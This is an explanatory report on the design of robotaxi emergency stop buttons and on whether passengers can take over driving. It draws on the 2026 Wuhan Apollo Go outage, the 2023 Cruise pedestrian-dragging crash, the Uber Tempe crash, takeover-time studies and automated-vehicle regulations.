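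If the shoulder is free, the robotaxi can do better by moving onto it before braking hard. It would stop about 9.6 seconds after the passenger pressed the button, five seconds later than the fastest possible stop but sooner than a gentle stop in the lane, and passengers could step out beside a barrier. If the nearest shoulder is a kilometre away, the extra 36 seconds are much harder to justify. A smoking phone might leave enough time to get there, but a burning seat probably would not, and stopping in the lane would then be less dangerous.

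Now suppose that traffic is dense and the passenger has only smelled the hot brakes of a lorry in the next lane. Stopping has no benefit. Hard braking risks the 32 km/h crash. A gentle in-lane stop avoids that crash but leaves the car stationary in the path of approaching traffic. Pulling over delays the trip by a minute or two and adds some risk when the robotaxi has to rejoin fast traffic from a standstill.

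The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium calls balancing these dangers the main concern in designing an emergency stop. It warns against stopping unnecessarily in fast traffic and against stopping too quickly. Its rule is to use a place outside the traffic lanes if one is immediately available, and otherwise to stop in the lane. This works well in both examples when there is a shoulder. Moving over first delays the stop by a few seconds if the fire is real and avoids most of the harm if it isn't. The rule is harder to apply on a long bridge, because the consortium does not say how many seconds count as "immediately".

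### Crashes from behind and injuries from braking

Waymo's advantage over human drivers is smallest in rear-end crashes. But the published figures don't separate cars that braked suddenly from cars waiting at a red light, so we can't use them to estimate how many crashes a stop button would add.

Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) reviews the 78 serious crashes that Waymo reported between mid-August 2025 and mid-March 2026. It concludes that Waymo probably could not have prevented most of them and that mistakes by human drivers were mainly to blame. This is reassuring about Waymo's driving but less so about sudden stops. A driver who follows too closely may well be at fault for hitting a car that brakes, but the passengers in that car still get hurt in a crash that would not have happened if it had kept moving.

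Researchers at the University of California, Irvine, found that driverless vehicles often make dangerous stops for harmless objects at the side of the road, according to Engadget. A button that let passengers brake hard would add a second source of unexpected stops.

Braking can also injure people without a collision. *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised* (Richman, 2026) describes workplace safety data, obtained by TechCrunch, in which test drivers at Waymo and Zoox reported at least 24 injuries from sudden braking and swerving in 2024 and 2025, including whiplash and sprains. Zoox test drivers said their modified Toyota Highlanders were still braking too hard in July 2026. One Zoox employee said the whole system sometimes shuts down, making the vehicle brake abruptly even at high speed.

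A hard stop can injure the people inside the vehicle. In one of the worst cases, a Waymo braked so hard after detecting children in its path that the test driver needed 175 days off work. If the braking saved a child, it was worth the injury, but the person hurt was an adult whose job was to sit at the wheel and watch the road. A passenger who is leaning forward to pick up a bag, or who has unbuckled to reach a crying child, could be hurt more badly.

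The figures can't be converted to an injury rate because Richman does not say how far the test drivers had travelled. They are also incomplete because, according to Engadget, employers have to report only some injuries. Test vehicles run newer software than passengers normally get, and they may brake hard more often. Still, the injuries are a good reason to reserve hard braking for cases where a few seconds matter.

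### A hundred cars in the road

On the evening of 31 March 2026, Apollo Go cars all over Wuhan stopped where they were. Police began receiving calls at about 8:57 p.m., and videos showed cars standing on main roads and elevated highways with their hazard lights flashing, according to Zhang (2026), in *Apollo Go autonomous vehicles stall in Wuhan, causing traffic disruption*. A traffic police officer said at least 100 cars were affected, while Carscoops reported around 200. Some stood in the middle lanes of a ring road.

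The police preliminarily attributed the stoppage to a "system failure" and said that everyone got out uninjured. But several other vehicles ran into the stopped cars, and videos of the collisions circulated online. ChinaEVHome's *Baidu-Backed Apollo Go Robotaxis Freeze Mid-Road in Wuhan After System Fault* (2026) mentions the driver of a Tank 300, a large SUV, who came upon an Apollo Go car that had suddenly stopped. The authorities held the driver only partly liable.

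The lack of injuries is only weak evidence that stopping is safe. If each of 100 stranded cars had a 1% chance of being in a crash that hurt someone, the chance that nobody got hurt that evening would still be more than one in three. A 1% risk of injury per stop would be far too high for a feature that passengers might use thousands of times a year.

There are two accounts of why the cars stopped. An unnamed source cited by Carscoops says that Baidu's engineers sent the cars a command to stop on the spot and collect data. According to 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), published a hundred days after the outage, the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud computers, which triggered their "minimal risk" strategy of stopping in place. Baidu had not published the cause by 5 September, when 金融科技日报's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reported that its cars had partially returned to Wuhan.

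In both accounts, the cars stopped in traffic although nothing was necessarily wrong with their brakes, steering or sensors. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University in Shanghai, told Wang (2026, *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*) that the cars should ideally have been able to pull over. At least one eventually did. Lu, the passenger who spent nearly two hours in his car, said it left the main carriageway after the in-car SOS system finally responded. The connection may have come back by then, but the car was evidently still able to drive.

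A pull-over button that also works when the car is stopped might have got Lu out of the middle of the road much sooner, if its request did not have to go through the cloud.

Stopping in place was easier to defend in December 2025, when a power cut knocked out San Francisco's traffic lights and Waymo's cars stopped where they were. Traffic is usually slow at a junction where the lights are out, so a stationary car is unlikely to be hit at high speed, and a single car waiting there for help is mostly an annoyance.

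Dozens of Waymos stopped during a blackout. Engineers normally judge whether an in-lane stop is safe enough by considering one vehicle on an otherwise working road. But a power cut or failed connection can stop a large part of a fleet at once, which does more harm than the same stops would separately, because traffic has fewer ways around them. Passengers mostly press stop buttons independently of one another, so they are much less likely to cause this kind of gridlock, although an earthquake could lead many of them to press at the same time.

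### The pull-over that dragged a pedestrian

Moving a driverless vehicle out of the traffic lane, the obvious lesson from Wuhan, can also be dangerous. In October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco badly injured someone while trying to do this.

Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, pieces together what happened from two investigation reports that Cruise commissioned. Philip Koopman is a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University. On the evening of 2 October, a woman was crossing a street against the signal when a Nissan with a human driver hit her and threw her into the path of the Cruise car, which had no passengers on board. Counting from the moment when the Cruise car hit her, at 18.6 mph, the main events were:

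- **0.23 seconds:** its left front wheel ran over her.
- **1.78 seconds:** it came to a stop, with her underneath.
- **1.83 seconds:** it started moving again, to pull over.
- **Within 5 seconds:** remote staff connected to the car, which was already on its way to the kerb.
- **5.8 seconds:** the car detected that a wheel was slipping and began to slow down. Her legs were causing the slip.
- **8.8 seconds:** it stopped for good, having dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

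Without the wheel slip, it might have dragged her up to 100 feet. She survived.

The car had therefore already stopped, correctly, but it stayed still for only a twentieth of a second. Its software had misidentified the crash as a side impact and lost track of the woman, although a side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout. Exponent, the engineering consultancy that wrote one of the two reports, found that the software had also misjudged the car's own position, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*. Exponent accepted that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and checked what had happened before driving on.

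California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. In its order, the department said the pull-over "increased the risk of, and may have caused, further injury to a pedestrian" (quoted in Cruise, 2024). It also accused Cruise of failing to disclose the manoeuvre. Cruise's investigators attributed that failure to poor leadership and bad judgement rather than an intention to mislead.

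Koopman argues that after a collision, a vehicle should wait briefly for remote staff even if it is blocking the road. In this case the staff connected within five seconds, so the wait could have been short. He suggests that Cruise might have designed the car to pull over so soon because the company had faced intense criticism for cars that stopped and blocked traffic. Public anger after an outage like Wuhan's pushes companies towards the same behaviour that injured this woman.

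The case also affects how a stop button should work. A passenger in the Cruise car would probably have felt the bumps and might have seen the woman on the bonnet. Pressing a button that only requests a pull-over would have requested the manoeuvre the car was already making. A control that means "stop here and don't move" could have shortened the dragging if the passenger had pressed it within the first few seconds, and could have kept the car still afterwards until somebody had looked underneath.

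### Giving the vehicle a reason

The best response to a press depends on things that a passenger often knows and the ADS does not:

- If the passenger just wants to get out, the vehicle should pull over somewhere convenient.
- If there is a fire in the cabin, it should get out of the lane and brake hard, or stop in the lane if there is nowhere to go within seconds.
- If it may have hit somebody, it should stop and stay exactly where it is.
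- If it is driving erratically, a controlled stop in the lane may be better than a pull-over, because changing lanes relies more heavily on software that seems to be failing.
- If someone outside is threatening the passengers, it should probably keep moving.

A single button cannot distinguish between reasons for stopping. Two buttons can to some extent, but only if they separate cases that need different responses. Google's patent and Waymo's later application separate ordinary requests from urgent ones. This helps in a fire, but a passenger who sees flames and one who has just felt the car run over somebody would both press the urgent button, although they need different responses. Labelling the buttons by what the vehicle will do, such as "Pull over" and "Stop here", might work better. Frightened passengers would still have to choose between them, and some will choose badly, for example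 by pressing "Stop here" on a motorway when they feel sick.

People can give any reason for stopping in a voice call, but staff may take up to a minute to answer. The Cruise case suggests staff can connect much faster when the vehicle opens the link automatically, although they still need a few seconds to understand what they are seeing.

The vehicle can gain some of that time by braking gently when the passenger presses the button, while an automated voice asks whether there is a fire or someone is hurt. Three seconds of braking at 2 m/s² would slow it from 100 km/h to 78 km/h. If the passenger answered "fire" and there was nowhere to pull over, hard braking would stop the vehicle 6.6 seconds after the press, two seconds later than if it had braked hard from the start. If the passenger said the press was a mistake, the vehicle could speed up again, and the driver behind would have needed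 to do little more than ease off the accelerator. The question would have to be short, and a passenger who is unconscious, panicking or unable to speak the language might not answer it.

Cabin sensors can help the vehicle decide how to respond when someone presses the stop button. A smoke detector doesn't depend on what the passenger says, though it could mistake a passenger's vape for a fire. A press and a smoke alarm together are much better evidence of a fire than either alone, and could justify braking hard without asking the passenger first. If the vehicle has detected an impact in the last minute, a press should probably make it stay put. Sensors are less useful when the software misinterprets their data, as Cruise's did.

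If the vehicle still doesn't know why someone pressed the button, the consortium's rule is a reasonable default at city speeds, because stopping in the lane there seldom does much harm. On a motorway, the better default is to keep slowing gently and take the first shoulder or exit, stopping in the lane only if there is evidence of a fire, a collision or failing software. This would be the wrong choice for some passengers, but it does far less damage than an in-lane stop when the press is a mistake.

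### Getting out

A stop helps in a fire only if the passengers can leave. In Wuhan, many passengers could have opened the doors but were afraid to. Some hesitated because of the heavy traffic and called the police instead, according to the police officer quoted by The Standard. They were probably right, because crossing a single motorway lane on foot takes about two and a half seconds, and a car at 100 km/h travels about 69 metres in that time, slightly more than its braking distance.

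Passengers received conflicting instructions about whether to get out. A woman named Zhou told reporters that her car kept warning her about a problem and against opening the door. It drove on for more than ten minutes and then stopped on an elevated road, where she waited until traffic police happened to pass and helped her out (HK01's *蘿蔔快跑癱瘓？*). 金融科技日报 reports that staff told another passenger to get out.

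The right advice to passengers, like the right kind of stop, depends on the reason for stopping. In a fire, passengers have to leave at once, even into traffic, so the doors must open from the inside without power or permission from staff. If the car has broken down in a middle lane, passengers are usually safer staying inside with seat belts fastened until somebody has slowed or stopped the traffic. The consortium sensibly suggests that the vehicle warn passengers about other vehicles passing nearby, but it should also tell them which door to use. The cameras and other sensors that monitor traffic during the trip could keep running after the stop so that the vehicle can tell passengers when a gap is coming, which would matter most to someone who is blind or carrying a child.

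Getting to the shoulder does not solve the problem on every road. Lu's car finally drove itself there at about 10 p.m., but he stayed inside until police and an Apollo Go driver arrived at about 11 p.m. He said he wouldn't have known which way to walk. On an elevated road like that, a working vehicle should skip the shoulder and drive to the next exit unless its passenger is in immediate danger.

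## Whether a passenger can take over the driving

Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explained why automating a job can make the part left to people harder. Her paper is mostly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Designers automate what they can, then expect an operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. But a failing plant usually needs unusual actions, so the operator has to be more skilled than average despite being out of practice.

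Manual skills fade without use, so an experienced operator of an industrial plant who only watches it gradually becomes an inexperienced one. Inexperienced operators overcorrect and then can't tell whether the plant or their own correction is causing the trouble. Operators also need time to understand what the plant is doing. When people ran plants by hand, they might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for it. However motivated they are, people can't keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it.

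*The ironies of human factors* (2025), a response to Bainbridge, explains that supervisors who never had the skill to do the task themselves wouldn't know what to look for and would be useless if they had to take over. Many robotaxi passengers are in this position.

Bainbridge recommended shutting machines down automatically if stopping them is easy and cheap. She considered machines that have to keep going, such as aircraft, a harder problem. A car is easy to stop on a slow street, but on a motorway it is more like an aircraft, so some people want a passenger to be able to drive it.

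### From the request to a steady car

Suppose a passenger in a driverless car at 100 km/h is reading a message when the ADS asks them to drive, because it can't get through the roadworks ahead. The passenger has to:

1. notice the takeover request;
2. look up at the road and the mirrors;
3. understand the scene, including which lane is closed and whether another car is alongside;
4. decide whether to brake, steer or carry on;
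5. put down the phone, get their hands and feet to the controls and start driving;
6. steady the car, holding its lane and speed without overcorrecting.

The car covers 27.8 metres in every second that this takes.

Takeover time covers the first five steps. Takeover quality is how well the person drives, mostly during the sixth. *A Study on the Entire Take-Over Process-Based Emergency Obstacle Avoidance Behavior* (Li, Xuan and Li, 2023) similarly divides the process into reaction, control and recovery phases.

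Researchers stop timing a takeover at different points. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, notes that some stop when the driver touches the wheel or presses a button, while others wait for a deliberate input, usually turning the wheel by more than two degrees or pressing the brake pedal by more than 10%. Neither measure shows whether the driver has understood the scene. Someone can grab the wheel in a second without checking the mirrors, so a short takeover time may just mean that they skipped a step.

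### How long drivers take

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined results from 129 experiments with a total of 4,556 participants, nearly all in driving simulators. The experiments gave 520 average takeover times for different situations, ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds.

Much of this range reflects how rushed people were. When researchers compared long and short warnings in the same experiment, drivers took 1.35 seconds longer on average with the long warning. The slowest average came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown, which gave drivers little reason to hurry. Drivers with time to spare check their mirrors or adjust their seat before taking over, so a long takeover time doesn't prove they couldn't have been quicker.

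In *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) studied takeovers without time pressure, such as a driver might make before leaving a motorway. They put 26 drivers in a simulator and asked them either to read a newspaper or to monitor the system until it prompted them to take over. Drivers who were reading took longer, and their times varied more. The times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds at a simulated 70 mph, according to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017).

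People may take over faster on a real road than in a simulator. *Transition to Manual* (Eriksson, Banks and Stanton, 2017) compared simulator drivers with 12 people who drove a Tesla on English motorways with Autopilot steering and controlling the speed. The motorway drivers took over about a second and a half faster. Real traffic probably made them more alert, but they had also completed extra driver training, and a safety driver sat beside them.

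Professionals are faster still. Eriksson and colleagues cite Google's figure of 0.84 seconds for its test drivers, from 272 takeovers on public roads. Liang and colleagues calculate an average of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers.

| Who took over | Takeover time | Distance at 100 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Google's test drivers, average | 0.84 s | 23 m |
| Experiments combined by Zhang and colleagues, average | 2.72 s | 76 m |
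| Motorway drivers without time pressure, median | 3.08 s | 86 m |
| Simulator drivers without time pressure, median | 4.56 s | 127 m |
| Slowest takeover on the motorway | 15.41 s | 428 m |
| Slowest takeover in the simulator | 25.75 s | 715 m |

A designer who relied on the average times would give many people too little time to take over. Liang and colleagues point out that a minority of drivers take much longer than average. The averages also leave out people who never responded, which sometimes happened in the experiments that Zhang and colleagues combined.

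Giving everyone a very long warning doesn't fully solve this, because drivers may take an early request for a false alarm. Liang and colleagues conclude that no fixed warning time suits everyone. They suggest that the car should predict how long the driver will need in the current situation and add a margin. This is hard even with a car's regular driver, and a robotaxi would have to do it for a passenger whose driving it has never observed.

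### Fast takeovers can be bad ones

*Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* cites an experiment in which drivers reacted fastest with three seconds' warning but most safely with seven. It also cites another experiment in which drivers were most aware of what was happening around them when they had 16 to 30 seconds. At 100 km/h, a car travels 194 metres in seven seconds and more than 800 metres in 30.

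Even seven seconds may be too short a time to take over when there is no emergency. Alexander Eriksson warned that drivers who feel rushed might swerve, change lanes suddenly or brake hard. This is acceptable to avoid a crash, but otherwise it endangers people nearby.

Reaction times can also be a poor measure of how difficult a takeover was. *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk* describes a simulator experiment in which 30 drivers took an average of 3.12 seconds to react. The gap to the vehicle in front and that vehicle's changes in speed did not significantly affect reaction time, but both affected how long the drivers took over the control phase that followed.

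In another experiment, described in *The Identification of Non-Driving Activities with Associated Implication on the Take-Over Process*, researchers let the car drift 1.5 metres off course before alerting the driver. Drivers with nothing else to do had their hands on the wheel in about 1.3 seconds but needed about 4.2 seconds to get the car back to a safe position. Those who had been watching videos or reading the news needed 4.7 to 5 seconds. The car typically drifted about 2.8 metres, most of the width of a motorway lane, before it started to come back.

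Steadying the car can take much longer than that. Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014), in *Transition to manual*, analysed data from 37 experienced drivers on a simulated motorway with a 70 mph speed limit. The automation switched off every six minutes on one drive, and on another when the driver had looked away from the road for ten seconds. After about ten seconds of manual driving, the drivers steered more steadily if the automation had switched off at regular intervals. On both drives, they took around 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise their position in the lane, which is roughly a kilometre at 100 km/h.

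Wobbling within a lane for 40 seconds might not matter on an empty road, but it matters much more next to a lorry or in a lane narrowed by roadworks, where an ADS might well hand over control.

A person who takes over also has to relearn the steering if it behaves differently from the last time they drove. Russell, Harbott and colleagues tested this in a real car by changing how far the front wheels turned for a given turn of the steering wheel (*Motor learning affects Car-To-Driver handover in automated vehicles*). Twenty-two drivers took part on a test track (R&D World, *Taking Back Control of an Autonomous Car Affects Human Steering Behavior*, 2016). The researchers told the drivers about the change and let them try the steering on a straight, but the drivers still steered differently and less well, according to IOL's *Retaking control of autonomous cars is tricky*. A robotaxi passenger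 would probably never have driven that model before and would have no chance to practise first.

### Phones, sleep and practice

Some experiments varied one factor at a time, so Zhang and colleagues could estimate each factor's effect. Holding a phone or tablet added 1.33 seconds to the average takeover time, during which a car at 100 km/h travels 37 metres. Looking at something that drivers did not have to hold added only 0.29 seconds, so much of the delay probably comes from putting the device down and moving the hands to the wheel.

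People whose eyes had been closed took 1.19 seconds longer to take over, though five or fewer experiments tested this. Those participants were not necessarily asleep, and a person who wakes from deep sleep can be groggy for several minutes. A car at 100 km/h travels 1.7 kilometres in one minute. Zhang and colleagues say that extreme cases, such as a driver who has fallen asleep, can cause accidents without showing up in an average. They couldn't estimate the effect of alcohol.

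Drivers took over about a second faster the second time, and about half a second faster if they could see the request coming. Most of the experiments tested the same people repeatedly, so the published average times are shorter than they would be for first takeovers alone. A passenger might take hundreds of robotaxi rides before the first takeover request.

Bainbridge noticed the same problem in factories. The operators of the most reliable machines may need the most training, since they rarely have to intervene and so get no practice at work. An airline can send its pilots to a simulator, but a robotaxi company is unlikely to do the same for its passengers.

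### Taking over without a request

Many people who want a steering wheel in a driverless car imagine grabbing it when the car does something alarming, rather than in response to a takeover request. Research on takeover times is a poor guide to such cases, because Zhang and colleagues included only takeovers that followed a request or a critical event on the road.

People who take over by choice have a big advantage because they are already looking at the road. They may have noticed the danger and decided what to do before they touch the controls. *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems* (Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues, 2024) analysed interviews with 99 people who used a test version of Tesla's Full Self-Driving, which a driver has to supervise. One felt safe while keeping a foot near the accelerator almost all the time, to override the car if it braked suddenly. Another,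 who also felt safe, braked whenever the car seemed to be slowing too late for a stop sign.

These people were sitting at the wheel, and their job was to watch the road. A passenger in the back of a robotaxi can't reach a pedal and has to notice the danger without being asked to look for it.

The passenger may also be wrong about the danger. *Planning for Automated Vehicles with Human Trust* (Sheng, Pakdamanian and colleagues, 2021) cites evidence that people who trust an automated car less take over from it more often, and uses this to plan routes that account for the driver's trust. In the paper's example, the car can safely handle every pedestrian, obstacle and oncoming truck, but the driver doesn't know this and may take over. Such a takeover makes nobody safer, and it creates a new danger if the person drives badly.

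This makes a mistaken takeover worse than a mistaken stop request. If a car swerves to avoid a cyclist the passenger hasn't seen, and the passenger asks it to stop, the ADS can finish going round the cyclist before stopping. If the passenger instead takes the wheel and steers back, the car may hit the cyclist.

### Google's volunteers

Google once planned to sell something closer to an automated freeway car, with a person ready to take over. In autumn 2012 it lent its test cars to employees from outside the project for their freeway commutes. The employees promised in writing to watch the road the whole time and be ready to drive, and they knew cameras were filming them.

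Google at first relied on volunteers in its cars to take over the driving when needed, but this didn't work. Google later described one man who turned round at 65 mph to look in the back seat for his laptop so that he could charge his phone. John Krafcik, then the head of Waymo, told reporters in 2017 that other volunteers had put on make-up or fallen asleep. He said people found it hard to take over because they had lost track of what was happening around them. Google decided to build a car that would never need its passengers to drive, and in 2014 it showed a prototype without a steering wheel.

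Google published anecdotes rather than rates, so it is hard to know how many of the volunteers behaved like this. Its trained test drivers, whose job was to watch, took over in less than a second on average, but some of the volunteers stopped watching once the car seemed to drive well. Robotaxi passengers haven't promised to watch, and the company tells them they don't have to.

### The crash in Tempe

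Being paid to watch isn't always enough either, as the Uber crash that killed Elaine Herzberg showed. She was pushing her bicycle across a road at night. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents in the United States, used the car's data and a video of Rafaela Vasquez, its operator, to reconstruct the final seconds:

- **5.6 seconds before the impact:** the ADS detected Herzberg when the car was doing about 44 mph, roughly 110 metres away. It then kept changing its mind about whether she was a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and each time it lost its record of where she had been heading.
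- **1.2 seconds before:** it worked out that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed it to hold back from emergency braking for one second, in case it was a false alarm.
- **About 1 second before:** Vasquez, who had been looking down, looked back at the road.
- **0.2 seconds before:** the car sounded an alert and began to slow.
- **0.02 seconds before:** Vasquez took hold of the steering wheel, which switched off the ADS.
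- **0.7 seconds after:** she braked.

The alert came 0.2 seconds before the crash, too late for any driver to use. In practice, Uber was relying on its operator to notice danger and take over without being prompted. The NTSB concluded that Vasquez would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe if she had been paying attention.

The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone. It also blamed Uber for assessing the risks badly, supervising its operators poorly and doing too little about automation complacency, people's tendency to stop checking a machine that usually works. A few months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one.

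The crash shows Bainbridge's problem in a car whose operator was trained, paid, sitting at the wheel and on camera. Almost nothing had been happening on the road, and several seconds of inattention were enough for the operator to miss the danger. We can't tell from one crash how often operators miss a danger, and Google's test drivers evidently caught many.

### Ten seconds' notice under UN Regulation 157

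Some cars do legitimately expect a person to take over. UN Regulation 157, which many countries in Europe and elsewhere apply, sets rules for cars that drive themselves on motorways with a driver still in the seat (Level 3). It came into force in 2021 for speeds of up to 60 km/h, and an amendment later raised the limit to 130 km/h. A handover works roughly like this:

1. While the ADS is driving, it checks that the driver is in the seat, has a seat belt on and is available to drive. It needs at least two recent signs of this, such as eye movements, head movements or use of the controls. If it can't find them, it warns the driver, and it makes a takeover request if the warning goes unanswered for 15 seconds.
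2. If it knows that it will have to hand over, for example at a motorway exit, it makes the request early enough to stop the car before that point if the driver does nothing. If the problem is unexpected, it makes the request as soon as it detects the problem.
3. The ADS keeps driving after the request. Within four seconds, the request has to become more insistent.
4. If the driver still hasn't responded after at least ten seconds, the ADS brings the car to a stop with its hazard lights on, normally braking no harder than 4 m/s². After a severe fault, it may start doing this at once.
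5. If a crash is imminent, the ADS brakes or steers to avoid it without waiting for the driver.

At 100 km/h the car covers 278 metres in those ten seconds. Braking at 4 m/s² then takes another seven seconds and 96 metres. The car would have stopped before the slowest driver in Eriksson and Stanton's simulator took over, though that driver might have hurried had they known it was about to stop.

Under the regulation, the car therefore prompts the driver to take over and stops automatically if they don't, much as Bainbridge recommended. It needs this fallback even though its driver holds a licence, sits at the controls and has passed a check within the last half-minute.

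The regulation also limits takeovers that drivers start themselves. A light touch on the wheel shouldn't override the steering, so that a knee or a dropped bag doesn't do it by accident. The ADS may also reduce or ignore a driver's input if it detects that the input is about to cause a collision. This would protect the cyclist in the earlier example only if the ADS had detected the cyclist. It also means a driver can't rely on the wheel to override an ADS that has misread the road.

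### From drivers to passengers

All the participants in these experiments were drivers who sat at the controls and knew they were in a study of automated driving, so none was in the position of an ordinary robotaxi passenger. In Eriksson and Stanton's simulator, the car had usually been driving itself for less than a minute before it prompted the driver to take over.

Even a sober, alert adult in a robotaxi may not have driven for ten years. Most passengers sit in the back, so they would have to climb into the front seat of a moving car before they could reach the wheel. The experiments didn't time that. The published takeover times are therefore probably a minimum for most passengers, who would probably also drive worse afterwards than the participants did.

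Some passengers would do much better than this. A professional driver who happens to be sitting in the front and watching the road might match the people in the motorway study. A company could use cameras to look for signs of readiness, as Level 3 cars do, and offer the controls only to passengers who pass. (Checking that they hold a licence is a separate problem.)

But even a good driver needs time to take over. If an ADS can drive safely for another 30 seconds while a passenger puts down their phone and studies the traffic, it can normally use that time to pull over instead. If it can't keep driving for even three seconds, most passengers will be too late. Bainbridge argued similarly that when a failure in a factory develops within seconds, the response has to be automatic, and that nobody should build the plant if no reliable automatic response is possible and the consequences of failure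 are unacceptable.

This argument fails if the ADS has made a mistake that it hasn't detected, as Uber's did. A passenger who happens to be watching might then save a life. A stop control would be enough for many such mistakes, but braking alone won't save a car that is drifting into oncoming traffic. A skilled passenger could do more there if they were already watching and had a steering wheel in front of them. Judging by Google's volunteers, however, few passengers would keep watching for long, and those who didn't could make mistakes with the wheel.

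Passengers' skills may also get worse. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would never acquire those skills. Today, most adult robotaxi passengers who can drive learned in ordinary cars and have driven them for years. If robotaxis become common, more passengers will have let their driving lapse or never learned, and robotaxis are most useful to those people.

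### Taking over after the vehicle has stopped

Supporters of manual takeover can reply that passengers don't need to take over at 100 km/h, because the vehicle could first stop or slow to walking pace. This removes most of the difficulty. A stationary car travels no distance during the 25 seconds a passenger might need to start driving. The passenger could even spend five minutes changing seats, finding the controls and looking around, much as control-room operators prepare by arriving early.

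Starting from a standstill also makes steering easier, because the person can get used to it while the car is moving slowly. Police officers already take over stationary Waymos this way, with the company's permission, when a car is blocking the road.

Handing over control at walking pace is riskier than at a standstill, because at 5 km/h a car moves 3.8 metres in the 2.72 seconds an average takeover takes, which could be enough to hit someone standing in front of it. It makes more sense for the car to stop completely before the handover and limit its speed afterwards. With a limit of 10 km/h, a passenger could move a stranded car 50 metres in 18 seconds, and they would be much less likely to cause a serious crash by overcorrecting or pressing the wrong pedal.

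Letting a passenger take over would be useful on an ordinary street. If a robotaxi stops across a junction and its ADS can't continue, a sober passenger who can drive could move it to the kerb while remote staff watch through the cameras. This might be quicker than waiting for the company's driver, and the passenger could decline. It wouldn't help if the car were empty or its brakes or steering had failed.

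On a fast road, limiting a passenger to a low speed creates a new danger. Lu, the passenger stranded on the ring road in Wuhan, might have wanted to drive the car to the edge himself. But at 10 km/h, changing lanes could easily take eight seconds, and a car approaching at 100 km/h covers 222 metres in that time. Lu would have needed a long gap in the traffic and the experience to judge one. Without the limit, he would have had to accelerate hard into fast traffic in an unfamiliar car. It would often be safer to wait until police had slowed or stopped the traffic, and by then somebody trained to move the car might have arrived too.

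A passenger also has to know what is around the car before moving it. The Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco stopped, then moved off again with a woman underneath it. A passenger trying to clear the road could make the same mistake, so the car's controls should stay locked after any possible collision until somebody has looked underneath.

Taking over from a standstill is therefore a reasonable way to move some stranded cars, but it can't rescue passengers from a car that is driving dangerously, because they would have to stop it first.

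## What manual takeover would require

If passengers had to be able to take over, every robotaxi trip would need someone on board who was licensed, sober, awake and sitting at the controls. The company would have to install the controls and protect the person behind them in a crash. California nearly adopted a similar rule in 2015, but the person at the controls would have supervised the car throughout the trip.

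### California's 2015 draft

A California law of 2012 told the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to write rules for vehicles that drive themselves, with or without a driver inside. The DMV published its first draft rules for public use of these vehicles on 16 December 2015. California DMV's *Summary of Draft Autonomous Vehicles Deployment Regulations* (2015) says that each vehicle would need an operator who would:

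- hold a driving licence and a special certificate from the DMV;
- monitor the vehicle at all times;
- be able to take control immediately if the technology failed or another emergency arose;
- answer for every traffic violation, even though the software was driving.

Manufacturers would also have to train operators behind the wheel. California's draft rules banned driverless cars without a steering wheel or brake pedal, according to *Google Is ‘Disappointed’ With California’s New Self-Driving Cars Rules* (Korosec, 2015). That would have ruled out Google's prototype.

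The DMV intended to exclude driverless vehicles only until manufacturers had tested them more on public roads, and it promised to cover them in later rules. It also wanted operators to be able to override the ADS after a cyber-attack. The risk of such an attack is one of the better reasons for manual takeover, because a hacked ADS might fail to respond to a stop request.

Chris Urmson, who ran Google's self-driving car project, called the draft "perplexing" and objected that it excluded people who need to get around but cannot drive (Fortune (2016)). Stark quotes him in *Google's Chris Urmson Blogs at California's DMV* as saying that human drivers' mistakes already damage and destroy lives.

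The DMV held a workshop in Sacramento on 28 January 2016, hoping for a technical discussion of the legal wording. Advocates for blind people spoke up most, according to CBS News' *Regulators Get Input*. Jessie Lorenz, who is blind, took her four-year-old daughter to preschool by public transport and wanted to use a self-driving car instead. "Please don't leave my family out in the waiting room," she told officials. Brian Soublet, a lawyer for the DMV, replied that the agency appreciated the benefits for disabled people but had to focus on the safety of everyone on the road.

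John Simpson of Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group, thought the DMV had got the draft "exactly right". Urmson said that Google's car would not be available in California under these rules and that the company might launch it in Austin instead.

The DMV had good reason to be cautious, since no company had yet logged millions of driverless miles. But the draft relied on an ordinary person constantly monitoring the vehicle, which Google's volunteers had already failed to do. The DMV could have delayed driverless services until it had better evidence, instead of treating a licensed passenger as a dependable safeguard.

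California changed its position over the next two years. Squire Patton Boggs (2018), a law firm, dates the first revisions to September 2016 and a version covering driverless testing and deployment to October 2017. The state approved the final rules on 26 February 2018, and they took effect on 2 April. According to Jones Day's *California Approves Regulations for Driverless Autonomous Vehicles* (2018), the operator could now be a "remote operator", someone who is not in the driver's seat.

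California no longer requires a licensed person to be in the vehicle. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) explains that remote drivers and remote assistants must both hold a driving licence. It can be a foreign licence, so they can work from abroad.

Police can now send the manufacturer a notice when one of its vehicles breaks a traffic rule, whereas the 2015 draft held the operator responsible. The notice carries no specified penalty, so it may deter the company less than a ticket deters a driver.

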